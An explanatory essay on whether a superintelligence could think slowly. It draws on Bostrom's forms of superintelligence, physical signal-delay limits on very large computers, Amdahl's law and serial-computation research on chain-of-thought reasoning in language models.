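# Could a superintelligence be slow? Limits on the speed of thought and the pace of an intelligence explosion

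## Speed and intelligence as two separate measures of a mind

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. Writers often picture it as fast as well as clever, partly because electronic components switch far faster than neurons fire. But the definition doesn't mention speed, which leaves open whether a system that solves problems no human can solve could need a year for each answer. This matters for forecasts of how quickly AI could change the world, because many of the fastest forecasts involve AI systems building better AI systems, and a system that thinks slowly might also improve slowly.

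### What "fast" can mean

"Fast" can refer to several quantities, which can move in opposite directions. *Latency* is the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. *Throughput* is the total work finished per unit of time, including work done in parallel. *Serial speed* is the number of steps a system completes per second when each step needs the result of the one before. *Answer quality* is separate from all three, and covers how good the finished work is and whether the system can do it at all.

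Suppose an experienced engineer needs ten days to assess the safety of a bridge, working through 1,000 steps that must be done in order, at 100 a day. A city has ten bridges to assess and can hire one engineer who works at ten times normal speed, ten who work at normal speed, or one much better engineer who works at a tenth of normal speed.

The fast engineer delivers one assessment a day for ten days. The team of ten, with a bridge each, delivers all ten assessments on the tenth day. Both finish in the same time, but if the city must know by tomorrow whether to close a particular bridge, only the fast engineer can help. Putting the whole team on that bridge would not get the answer in time, because later steps need the results of earlier ones. The slow engineer takes 100 days per bridge and needs nearly three years for all ten, but may notice a way for a bridge to fail that the other eleven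 engineers would miss however long they looked.

| | Latency | Throughput | Serial speed | Speed ratio | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer at 10 times speed | 1 day | 1 a day | 1,000 steps a day | 10 | Normal |
| Ten engineers at normal speed | 10 days | 1 a day | 100 steps a day | 1 | Normal |
| One better engineer at a tenth of the speed | 100 days | 1 in 100 days | 10 steps a day | 0.1 | Higher |

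The *speed ratio* in the table is the time a skilled human needs for a task divided by the time the system needs to do the same task at the same quality. The value of 0.1 assumes that the slow engineer goes through the same 1,000 steps as other engineers, but a better engineer might skip some. If the slow engineer is skilled enough to see that 900 of the steps are unnecessary for an ordinary assessment, the remaining 100 take ten days, and the speed ratio is 1 even though the serial speed is still low. The ratio is undefined for work that no human can do, because there is no human time to divide. This limits its usefulness, since such work is what makes a superintelligence interesting.

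*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), makes a similar distinction using a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. In another of its examples, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

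### Bostrom's three forms and the mind they leave out

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Bostrom's definition, as reported in Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system, and it does best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as the typical human mind" but qualitatively much more intelligent (Bostrom's definition, as reported in Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*).

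The fast engineer is a small-scale version of the speed form, and the team of ten is a small-scale version of the collective form. The better engineer who works at a tenth of the normal speed fits none of Bostrom's forms, because his definition of the quality form requires a mind to be at least as fast as a human one. This requirement is easy to overlook. The chapter summary in *Superintelligence 5* omits it and describes the quality form as able to do things humans cannot do in practice, without necessarily being better or faster at the things they can.

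*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage from the book in which Bostrom considers the opposite extreme, an emulation (a software copy of a human brain) that runs a million times faster than the original and does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. He writes that at 10,000 times human speed, such a mind would watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which would seem to it like an hour and a quarter.) A mind running at one ten-thousandth of human speed would get about 53 minutes of thinking out of a calendar year, so if it took a year to answer a question, its answer would be limited to what it could work out in those 53 minutes.

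Definitions of superintelligence based on performance seem to include a mind that thinks slowly. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) describes a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain", with no condition on speed. He lists faster processing as one advantage of machines and better architectures and learning algorithms as another, and suspects that the second may matter more.

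The definition still has to take some account of time. A person with a pencil, enough paper and unlimited time can carry out by hand every step of any computer program. If time didn't count, that person could match any machine whose program they had, and the definition would no longer separate human from superhuman intelligence. Much intellectual work also has a deadline. A surgeon in an emergency, a negotiator or an air traffic controller who took a year to decide would fail at the job.

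So the definition needs some time limit, but human speed looks stricter than necessary. A proof or chip design that takes a year keeps most of its value, especially if people would have needed fifty years to find it or would never have found it. A mind that produces such things has a fair claim to be superintelligent in research and design, the work an intelligence explosion would depend on, but not in work that cannot wait. Whether it greatly exceeds people in *nearly all* intellectual work then depends on how much of that work can wait. Bostrom settles the matter by stipulating a minimum speed.

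Large organisations already combine high ability with slow thought. *Superintelligence 5* uses the retailer Target as an example. When somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee reacts at ordinary human speed, and the company as a whole does not think about the theft. It did its thinking over the preceding months or years, when it worked out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. A slow superintelligence could presumably also prepare answers in advance and leave a simpler, quicker system to deliver them. This would hide its latency only in situations it had foreseen.

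### Intelligence explosions and takeoff speed

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good imagined a machine able to surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research and everything else.

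Good's reasoning, even if every step holds, concerns how capable each machine is, not the time between one machine and the next. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom assumes that this time shrinks. In the scenario he describes, "each cycle is faster than its predecessor", and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. The total time depends heavily on that assumption. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, ten rounds take just under two years. If every round takes a year, they take ten years. If each round takes twice as long as the one before, because each new system is cleverer but also slower, they take 1,023 years.

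*Takeoff speed* usually refers to how much calendar time passes between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three kinds of takeoff, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's post on the following chapter, summarises as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A takeoff of three weeks would fall between the fast and moderate categories. The kind of takeoff determines which responses are feasible. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but does not rule out a slow one.

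*Superintelligence 6* also breaks Bostrom's case into steps, and slow thought would matter at one of them. Bostrom expects a "crossover", a point after which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. He argues that from then on, the effort put into improving the system climbs ever faster, in line with the system's growing capacity. But capacity can grow in quality while falling in speed, and a system that has better ideas but takes longer over each does not obviously put more effort per month into the next round of improvement than its predecessor did. The post's author is also unconvinced by Bostrom's argument, but for a different reason, and finds it most doubtful that progress before the crossover would be explosive or that the crossover would be close.

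### The argument for slowness

The case for a slow superintelligence and a slower intelligence explosion rests on four premises. A "thought" here means a complete piece of reasoning that ends in a usable result, such as a judgement on a proposed chip design, so the time per thought is a latency.

1. Much greater intelligence needs much more computation per thought.
2. More computation per thought makes each thought take longer.
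3. Better hardware, parallel processing or extra copies cannot make up the loss.
4. The pace of self-improvement depends on the time per thought.

If all four hold, every gain in intelligence also slows thought, so an intelligence explosion would tend to slow itself down. It might still happen, but more slowly than Bostrom assumed in 2009, or it might gradually stop.

To show that greater intelligence needs more computation, one must first say how much greater it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, and that even an agreed ranking of systems would not determine what numbers to attach to them. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is logarithmic in those odds. A more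 basic objection follows from the AI researcher François Chollet's view, as the paper recounts it, that intelligence is capability per unit of input, where the inputs can include the computation spent on an answer. On this view, a system that needs more computation for the same result is less intelligent by definition. It seems safer to compare particular tasks and ask how much more computation it takes to solve a problem that has defeated the best people than one that a good specialist can solve. The answer must hold for the best available method, since a better algorithm may reach the same result with less computation.

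One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* suggests a mechanism that would make the work of thinking grow steeply with intelligence. In people, intelligence correlates with working memory, the number of ideas a mind can hold at once. If a mind compares every idea in working memory with every other, the work grows as the square of the number of ideas, so going from five to nine roughly triples it. If the mind tries every possible ordering of them, the work grows as the factorial, from 120 orderings to 362,880, about 3,000 times as many. This is speculation about how brains operate, and nobody in the discussion tested it, but it illustrates the kind of evidence needed to support the premise, a growth law and a reason to think that real minds follow it.

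A large increase in computation need not take any extra time, because a thousand calculations that do not depend on one another can run on a thousand processors and finish together. Anyone who argues that more computation means longer thoughts therefore has to show either that the added work lengthens the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps in the task, or that the machine must grow so large that signals take much longer to cross it.

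Faster hardware can make up the loss if its serial speed grows by more than the number of steps in the chain. If a more intelligent system needs a chain of steps 100 times as long and runs on hardware with 1,000 times the serial speed, it finishes a thought in a tenth of the time. The premise holds only if the number of steps grows by more than the serial speed of the hardware available when the system is built, which may be much better than today's. Whether the system counts as slow also depends on what it is compared with. A superintelligence could be slower than the AI system that designed it, which would be enough to slow an intelligence explosion, and still be far faster than any person.

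Extra copies raise throughput, as the ten engineers did. *Superintelligence 5* gives three reasons why a group cannot generally replace one faster mind: the task has to be divisible, the members lose time communicating, and each member takes longer than the faster mind to finish a single unit of work. The post also considers an advantage of groups, that their members bring different knowledge and approaches, but replies that a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. That reply does not help a slow mind, which lacks the time to do this. A defender of the premise must show that the problems that set the pace of AI research mostly cannot be divided among copies.

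Judging how much slower thinking would slow self-improvement requires evidence about how time is spent in AI development. If thinking takes up a tenth of each round of improvement, and experiments, training runs and factory work fill the rest, then doubling the thinking time lengthens the round by only 10 percent. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 6* mentions among Bostrom's critics, holds that faster thought cannot speed up progress very much, because slower processes soon become the bottleneck. His argument supports a slow intelligence explosion, but it undercuts the premise that slow thinking would be the cause, since if Kelly is right, the length of a thought has little effect on the pace. The pace also depends on the size of the gain in each round, so a slower system that quadruples capability every two years keeps up with a faster one that doubles it every year.

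How much self-improvement must slow down for the argument to hold depends on how long one would otherwise expect a takeoff to last. For a takeoff to last ten years, self-improvement would have to run about 520 times slower on average if one had expected it to take a week, but only five times slower if one had expected two years.

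## How the size of a mind slows its signals

No signal can travel faster than light, about 300,000 km per second, so signals take longer to cross a larger machine. If greater intelligence needs more hardware and that hardware takes up more space, each thought could take longer, even when many processors share the work. The added time depends on how far the signals travel, how fast the parts work, and how often one part has to wait for another.

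### The signal-delay ratio

The futures researcher Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reviews the physical limits on very large computers and gives a simple measure of delay. A signal needs a time equal to length divided by signal speed to cross a system. Dividing that time by the time of one basic processing step gives the signal-delay ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × step time)

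S is the number of steps one part of the system could complete while it waits for a signal from the far side. In the human brain, signals travel about 0.1 m at about 100 m per second, which takes about a millisecond. A neuron also needs about a millisecond per step, so S is about 1. Sandberg's later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, puts S for the brain between 0.1 and 10, because signal delays range from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second.

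Light takes 3.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) to cross a data centre 1 km wide. Whether that is a long time depends on how fast the data centre's parts work.

| Time of one step | S for a system 1 km across | Largest system that keeps S at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0.003 | 300 km |
| 1 microsecond | 3 | 300 m |
| 1 nanosecond (a billionth of a second) | 3,000 | 30 cm |

The table assumes that signals travel in a straight line at the speed of light. Light in glass fibre travels about a third slower, cables bend, and network equipment adds delays, so the real limits are tighter. If a part has to wait for a reply to its signal, the sizes in the last column halve. Sandberg's figures for the internet show how much longer real delays can be than the table assumes. He gives the internet an S of about 3, which is consistent with a distance of 1,000 km, light-speed signals and steps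 of a millisecond. But he also mentions that delays between continents run to hundreds of milliseconds, which would put S in the hundreds with the same step time.

A high S may slow a system only slightly, because most steps may not need a signal from the far side. Suppose a fraction *f* of the steps in a chain must each wait for one signal to cross the whole system. The chain then takes 1 + *f* × S times as long as it would without any delay. In the 1 km data centre with nanosecond steps, a chain in which every step waits takes more than 3,000 times as long. If one step in a thousand waits, it takes about four times as long, and if one in 100,000 waits, the delay adds 3 percent. A designer can therefore avoid most of the delay by placing parts that often exchange signals close together, if the problem allows it.

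Even in the worst case, where a data centre waits for a signal to cross it after every step, it would complete about 300,000 steps a second, compared with perhaps 1,000 for a neuron. S measures signal delay relative to the speed of the system's own parts, so a high value can mean that signals are slow to arrive or only that the parts are very fast.

### How far a human-like mind could stretch

Sandberg also asks how large a human-like mind could be if it ran as software at normal human speed. The human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. Light travels 30,000 km in 100 milliseconds, more than twice the diameter of the Earth. Sandberg concludes that such a mind could extend about that far before signal delay began to limit its speed.

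This is 100 times the 300 km limit in the table for millisecond steps, because that limit is based on the time one neural step takes, while 30,000 km is based on the time the whole mind takes to respond. Parts that exchange signals within a millisecond in a real brain would have to stay within about 300 km of each other, but parts that only contribute to the overall response could be much further apart. Scattering the neurons at random over 30,000 km would make the mind much slower.

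The distance shrinks in proportion as the mind speeds up. At 1,000 times human speed it is 30 km, and at a million times human speed it is 30 m.

### Planet-sized brains

Futurists call a computer the size of a planet a "Jupiter brain". In an appendix, Sandberg sketches one such machine, Zeus, and two stranger ones, Uranos and Chronos. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Uranos is a swarm of structures that orbit a Sun-like star, as far out as the Earth is from the Sun, and run on the star's light. Chronos is a ball of quark matter, which is far denser than an atomic nucleus. It has a radius of about 100 km, and its parts change state as quickly as nuclear reactions.

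| System | Time of one step | Typical time for a signal to cross | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Zeus | 1 picosecond (a trillionth of a second) | 0.04 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Uranos | 1 picosecond | 660 seconds | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chronos | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds | 0.4 milliseconds | about 10²⁰ |

Chronos has by far the highest S, yet a signal crosses it in less time than it would take to cross a brain. It is also the least credible of the three designs. By the formula Sandberg gives, a non-rotating body with the mass of Chronos would collapse into a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 km, so the design depends entirely on rotation to keep it from collapsing.

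Uranos is slow, since a question and its answer take a total of 22 minutes to travel between two typical points. But a signal typically crosses Zeus in less time than a person needs to react. The later blog post similarly estimates that a planet-sized system with a radius of 6,000 km could complete about 25 steps a second if every step had to involve the whole system. If a decision took only a few such steps, a planet-sized mind could make it as quickly as a person does.

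Wiring fills almost all of Zeus's volume. Sandberg makes each processing node 0.3 mm wide, the distance light travels in one picosecond step, so that S is 1 within a node. He links each node to 100 others, 99 nearby and one far away. Two nodes share each link, so each node accounts for half a long cable. The cable is about 100 nanometres thick but averages 12,000 km in length, so half of it fills about 60 cubic millimetres, compared with 0.027 for the node. The cables take up about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes, or more than 99.9 percent of the ball. Sandberg therefore puts the nodes in a surface layer 1,350 m deep, like the cortex of a brain, and fills the interior with wiring. The wiring's true share could be even higher, because he assumes optical links, and 100 nanometres seems optimistic for a cable carrying visible light, which has a much longer wavelength.

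Gravity limits how large such a ball can get. The pressure at its centre grows with the squares of its density and radius, and Sandberg estimates that solid diamond would give way at a radius of about 9,760 km. Halving the density would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross. Sandberg also considers spinning the structure or giving its parts electric charges so that they repel each other.

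Heat is a more serious obstacle to packing a mind tightly. A ball of processors produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a larger ball runs hotter. The blog post calculates the largest radius at which a ball that cools only by radiation stays below 3,600 K, a temperature at which molecular matter melts. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly the power density of a computer chip, the radius is 29 cm. At the power density of a human brain, it is about 2 km. Zeus avoids the problem by producing almost no heat. It runs at 4 K, one degree above the background temperature of space, and can radiate only about 10 gigawatts from a surface larger than the Earth's. To stay within that limit, it must do nearly all its computing reversibly, that is, without erasing information, because erasing a bit always releases heat.

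Reversible computing gives a reason, separate from signal delay, for large minds to be slow. The blog post considers circuits made of quantum dots (tiny traps for single electrons). At full speed, heat limits a ball of these circuits to a radius of about 470 m. Running them at 3 percent of that speed cuts the heat a thousandfold and allows a radius of 470 km. The larger ball holds a billion times as much hardware, so it still does about 30 million times as much computing per second. The large, slow machine is therefore better for total throughput, though the small, fast one would usually answer a single question sooner. Which of them a superintelligence would resemble depends on what its makers wanted it for and on whether its problems could use so many slow processors at once.

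### Fast minds in a larger world

Signal delay also matters more when a mind speeds up without growing. In a post from about 2011, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, Cannell imagines a brain-like mind on electronic hardware that thinks a million times faster than a person. To this mind, light would seem to travel at 300 m per second, about the speed of a jetliner, and a message that takes around 0.2 seconds to reach a distant website would seem to take two days. For a mind a billion times faster than a person, the same message would seem to take years, and light would seem to travel at 30 cm per second. (The post says 300 cm, which is too high by a factor of ten.) Cannell concludes that the core of such a mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer, though it could keep a larger store of knowledge further away. At the corrected speed, the core would probably have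 to be smaller than 30 cm, because light would take a subjective second to travel that far.

Cannell expects minds of this kind to drift apart. He divides the time a message takes by the time a basic thought takes, which he puts at a millisecond for people. When messages took months to cross a continent, this ratio was above a billion. Groups developed new words and customs faster than they could pass them on, and dialects became separate languages. Modern networks have brought the ratio down to about 100, and cultures now seem to be converging. Speeding up thought a million-fold would raise the ratio to 100 million, and speeding it up a billion-fold would raise it to 100 billion, higher than it was in prehistory. Cannell thinks that at the highest speeds, cultures would form and die out in moments, and a world government or a single dominant AI would be unlikely.

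The engineer Keith Henson reaches a similar conclusion in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He asks how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks up, and suggests that poor communications contributed to the breakup of the Roman Empire, though he is unsure how far the example applies to uploaded minds. He allows two subjective seconds of delay for a question and its answer, so minds running at a million times human speed must be within 300 m of each other to hold a conversation. He imagines about 28 million minds arranged in a shell of that width, deep in the ocean, where water can cool them.

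In *Henson On Ems*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts most of the arithmetic in Henson's article but not its conclusion about society. He points out that people had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and still have many separate cultures now that they can talk almost without delay. The size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour than on message speed. Hanson's point also counts against Cannell, who compares the million-fold case with the eras of the Roman Empire and the pre-Civil War United States, both of which governed large territories despite slow messages. Slow messages make it harder to hold a group together, but they don't seem to determine whether it stays together.

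Hanson also doubts that minds would run so fast, since a million-fold speed-up should cost about a million times as much. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what a society of brain emulations might look like if they ran only as fast as their work paid for. The typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed. Two of them need to be within 15 km of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because a signal makes that round trip in a tenth of a millisecond, which they experience as a tenth of a second. Slower emulations can deal with anybody in their city without moving. Faster ones tend to gather near the centre, as do those whose jobs depend most on other people's work, although the very fastest are often at the edges. Speeds settle into classes, each about eight times faster than the one below, and a city may divide into regions for different speeds. Cooling pipes fill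 about half of the city's volume.

These details are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist, and they rest on economic reasoning as well as physics. But they show that a society can trade speed against distance without slowing everyone down. In Hanson's cities, for instance, managers run faster than the workers they supervise because a faster manager can coordinate more tasks.

Cannell and Henson describe small minds that stay fast but lose touch with one another. In their accounts, size makes a system less unified rather than slower, so neither shows that a large system must think slowly. A large mind could choose to act as one by running its parts more slowly to keep them in step, and it would need to slow them only as much as its size required. A commenter on Cannell's post also raises this option for long journeys through space.

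### Quick parts and a slow top level

Sandberg also suggests building large minds in levels to cope with slow signals. He notes that people react quickly even though their brains as a whole are slow, because low-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own and slower systems step in when needed. For example, a person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before feeling the pain. Sandberg conjectures that minds with many more levels could be much larger than a brain without losing their unity. Their highest levels would be slow, but this would hardly impair them, because the quicker levels would handle most tasks.

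The sizes in the first table show how this might work. Units up to 30 cm wide could work in nanosecond steps. Units within a cluster up to 300 m wide could exchange results every microsecond, and clusters within a region up to 300 km wide could do so every millisecond. A top level that spanned a planet could update about 25 times a second. At each level, signals would arrive roughly in time for the next step.

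Sandberg supports the claim about unity less well than the claim about speed. He cites experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, published in 1979 and 1985, which he takes to show that people credit their conscious minds with actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. Researchers still dispute what those experiments mean. In any case, findings about a brain whose parts are a few centimetres apart are weak evidence about a mind whose parts would be thousands of kilometres apart.

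Quick local parts also have to act on old information. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how fast it can respond. An agent can partly get round this by placing copies of itself near where it expects to act. The copies must then agree on what has happened and what to do, and Takahashi cites two theorems about computer networks that limit how reliably they can. One implies that when a network splits in two, the halves cannot keep answering requests and also guarantee that their answers are consistent. The other shows that if even one computer may fail and messages may take arbitrarily long, no method can guarantee that the remaining computers agree within a finite time. Takahashi adds that systems can usually avoid both problems in practice if they have time to wait. So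 the theorems matter for split-second reactions but give little reason to expect a design project to take years.

Takahashi also concludes that an agent can use only a limited amount of computing power within a given response time. If an answer is due in a microsecond, only hardware within 150 m can receive the question and reply. If it is due in a second, hardware up to 150,000 km away can contribute, enough to include a whole planet. Size hardly restricts a mind that has a day to think, unless its parts need to exchange signals very many times.

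Whether a layered mind counts as slow depends on how much a single cluster can do alone. Suppose a planet-sized mind has to design a chip. If a cluster 300 m wide is clever enough to do it and only needs to look things up elsewhere, a thousand enquiries to the far side of the planet add less than two minutes. Only decisions that need fresh information from everywhere would be slow, such as how to divide the planet's resources among projects. But perhaps the mind surpasses people only when all its clusters work on the same thought, each depending on what the others have just found. Its superhuman thinking would then run at the pace of the top level, however fast its parts were, just as a company with quick employees can still take months to settle its strategy. Sandberg assumes that the lower levels can do most of the work, which is hard to check for an unknown kind of mind.

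### Planets and data centres

Most of the limits on Zeus hardly affect a data centre. The pressure at the centre of a solid diamond ball 1 km across would be about 430 pascals, less than half a percent of air pressure at sea level. In Sandberg's formula, the ratio of wiring to nodes is proportional to the radius, so in a ball that size with the same parts and number of links per node as Zeus, long cables would take up only about an eighth as much room as the nodes.

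At this scale, heat forces engineers to spread chips out and accept longer signal delays. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, chips drawing 100 megawatts in total would fit into one cubic metre, which light would cross in about three nanoseconds, but nobody could cool such a block. The blog post models a ball with a radius of 1 km and coolant pipes running through it. When its quantum-dot circuits run at full speed, the pipes leave less than 1 percent of the volume for computing. At 3 percent of full speed, they leave 86 percent.

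These limits also determine how quickly delay grows as a builder adds hardware. If the parts could be packed equally tightly at any size, a thousand times as much hardware would be ten times as wide. But in the model with coolant pipes, the space for computing in a large ball grows only with the square of the radius. The same is true of a design like Zeus, in which long cables fill nearly all the space, and of hardware spread over a single floor. A thousand times as much hardware is then about 32 times as wide, and signals take 32 times as long to cross it. Delay increases with the amount of computation, as the argument for slowness requires, but much less than proportionally.

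A data centre 1 km across that grew in this way would become 32 km wide. Light would cross it in about a tenth of a millisecond, a tenth of the time a signal takes to cross a brain. For signal delay alone to make one thought last a year, signals would have to cross Zeus about 800 million times in sequence, or the original data centre more than nine trillion times.

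## Reasoning that cannot be split among processors or copies

The number of times signals must cross a machine in sequence depends largely on the problem. Some problems break into pieces that many processors can handle at once, but in others each step seems to need the previous step's result, so extra processors sit idle.

### The critical path and Amdahl's law

*Why "Deep" Often Means "Slow"*, a blog post about delays in AI systems, uses university courses to explain the critical path. Suppose a degree requires 40 one-term courses, and the longest chain of prerequisites is eight courses long. A student can finish sooner by taking many courses at once, but nobody can finish in fewer than eight terms. Computer scientists call the total number of steps (here 40) the *work* and the length of the critical path (here eight) the *depth*.

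Work and depth also limit how quickly a computer can finish a task. With N processors, a task takes at least as many time steps as its depth and, given a good schedule, at most about work / N + depth. A task with a million operations and a depth of 1,000 therefore takes between 1,000 and 2,000 time steps on 1,000 processors. Using a million processors could at best halve the time.

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a related point in 1967. Let s be the share of a task's running time on one processor that has to run in sequence, and suppose the rest divides perfectly among N processors. Amdahl's law is then:

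speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If the serial fraction s is 5 percent, 100 processors give a speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17. A million processors give about 20. Adding more cannot raise the speedup above 20, because the serial 5 percent still takes just as long.

| Serial share of the task | Speedup with 100 processors | With 1,000 | With 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
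| 5% | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 | 999 |

Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems, in which the parallel part grows much more than the serial part. His objection also applies to the argument for slowness. Suppose a thought would take 100 days on one processor, and five of those days are serial work that can't be split. On 100 processors, the thought takes 5.95 days. If a more intelligent system does 100 times as much parallel work per thought on 100 times as many processors, its thoughts also take 5.95 days, because the serial part has not grown.

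### Problems that seem to be serial

A method may use a long chain of steps that the problem itself doesn't require. Somebody who adds up 1,024 numbers by keeping a running total performs 1,023 additions in a row. But 512 processors could add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Computer scientists who work on complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, ask whether every problem has a shortcut like this.

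P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Theorists usually treat this as "reasonable time". NC is the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. The number of processors may grow as a fixed power of the input's size, but the time may grow only as a fixed power of the size's logarithm. Every problem in NC is also in P. Most theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, but nobody has proved it.

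Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call problems outside this parallel class "inherently serial". (They define the class with circuits and call it TC, but it contains the same problems as NC.) One of their examples is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row is on or off and eight simple rules determine each new row from the one above. Predicting one cell a million rows down seems to require working out the rows in between. Theorists have shown that Rule 110 is among the hardest problems in P to speed up in parallel, so a very fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem in P. Simulating many colliding particles is also inherently serial if the conjecture is true.

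The conjecture puts only a loose limit on how much parallel computing could speed up research. It concerns the worst cases of a problem, and Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may solve most of the cases that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. It also allows large speedups for problems outside NC. For an input of size one million, a typical NC method might need about 400 rounds, the square of the base-2 logarithm. A problem outside NC could still have a method that takes 1,000 rounds instead of a million, which would be a thousandfold speedup.

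Research problems such as "design a better AI system" also have no known input size, so a theorem about how time grows with input size can't be used to estimate how many days they will take. And much research consists of searching for something that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a proof. As Liu and colleagues note, problems beyond P are hard because of the amount of computation they need, not because the steps must be done in sequence, and many processors can test different candidates at once. So the conjecture gives a reason to believe that long, unavoidable chains of steps exist, but not that AI research contains one long enough to slow it down.

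### Why language models write out their reasoning

A language model sends its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can work on the whole input at once but needs the output of the layer before it, so one forward pass takes the same number of sequential steps whether the question is easy or hard. The standard design for language models is the transformer. In 2023, the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can, in a single pass, solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. These problems are a small part of NC.

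Merrill and Sabharwal then studied chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a chain of 10,000 tokens gives the model 10,000 passes in sequence. They showed in 2024 that if the chain can grow as a power of the input's size, a transformer can do any computation in P. A transformer can therefore reason serially, but it has to write the reasoning out token by token.

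*Why "Deep" Often Means "Slow"* shows how these delays multiply. If a model has 100 layers, writes 10,000 tokens per answer and needs 50 answers in a row to complete a programming task, it must run 100 × 10,000 × 50, or 50 million, layer steps in sequence. Waiting for other programs, such as a compiler, adds more delay.

Liu and colleagues argue that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call this the serial scaling hypothesis. They cite an experiment in which a program learned to control a simulated human body. Doubling the number of layers in its network helped more than making the layers 16 times as wide.

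Liu and colleagues also consider whether diffusion models could avoid the need for a long chain of steps. These models start with random noise and refine the whole output repeatedly, and some language models use this method to produce many tokens at once. They prove that the refinement steps, however many there are, add only a fixed amount of serial depth if the model is well trained and the space of possible answers doesn't grow more complex with the problem. Under these conditions, a diffusion model saves time only on problems that didn't need a long chain.

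### One long chain against many short ones

Several experiments have compared two ways for a model to spend the same amount of computation on a question. It can write one long chain of reasoning, or write several shorter ones independently and choose among the answers, for instance by majority vote.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, designed a task to favour long chains of reasoning. The model receives a list of links between numbered points and has to decide which of two points is connected to a starting point. In the simplest version, the points form two separate lines. The researchers prove that a method does no better than a coin toss if it looks up fewer than about half the number of points in a line, and that a vote among a million such attempts does no better either. The proof treats each step of reasoning as looking up one point's neighbours, which is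 a plausible but not established simplification of what a language model does.

The researchers also trained small, four-layer language models on another version with forks and dead ends. At the hardest level, a model trained to write out its whole search, including wrong turns, solved every test, while one trained to write only the shortest route solved none. The chance of guessing every turn correctly was 1 in 768, and each added level of difficulty divides it by four, so at twice the depth a model that guesses would need nearly 800,000 attempts on average. Repeatedly retraining a model on its own correct solutions lengthened its chains and raised its accuracy at a medium level from 21 to 92 percent.

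Less artificial tasks sometimes show the same pattern. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests whether models can carry out many steps in a row correctly. Google's Gemma 3 gained a lot from chain of thought, but only a little from a vote among short answers that used as many tokens in total. Liu and colleagues cite results from four mathematics benchmarks, where longer chains beat majority voting for the same number of tokens. They also cite results from a set of PhD-level science questions, where voting stopped helping but longer chains kept improving the results until they reached the maximum length of text the model could take in.

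Other experiments found the opposite. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), models with a budget of 16,000 tokens gained about 22 and 47 percent more accuracy from independent chains than from two ways of stretching a single chain. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compares ten independent solutions with up to 40 rounds in which a model revises its own answer. For the same number of tokens, the independent solutions were much more likely to include a correct one.

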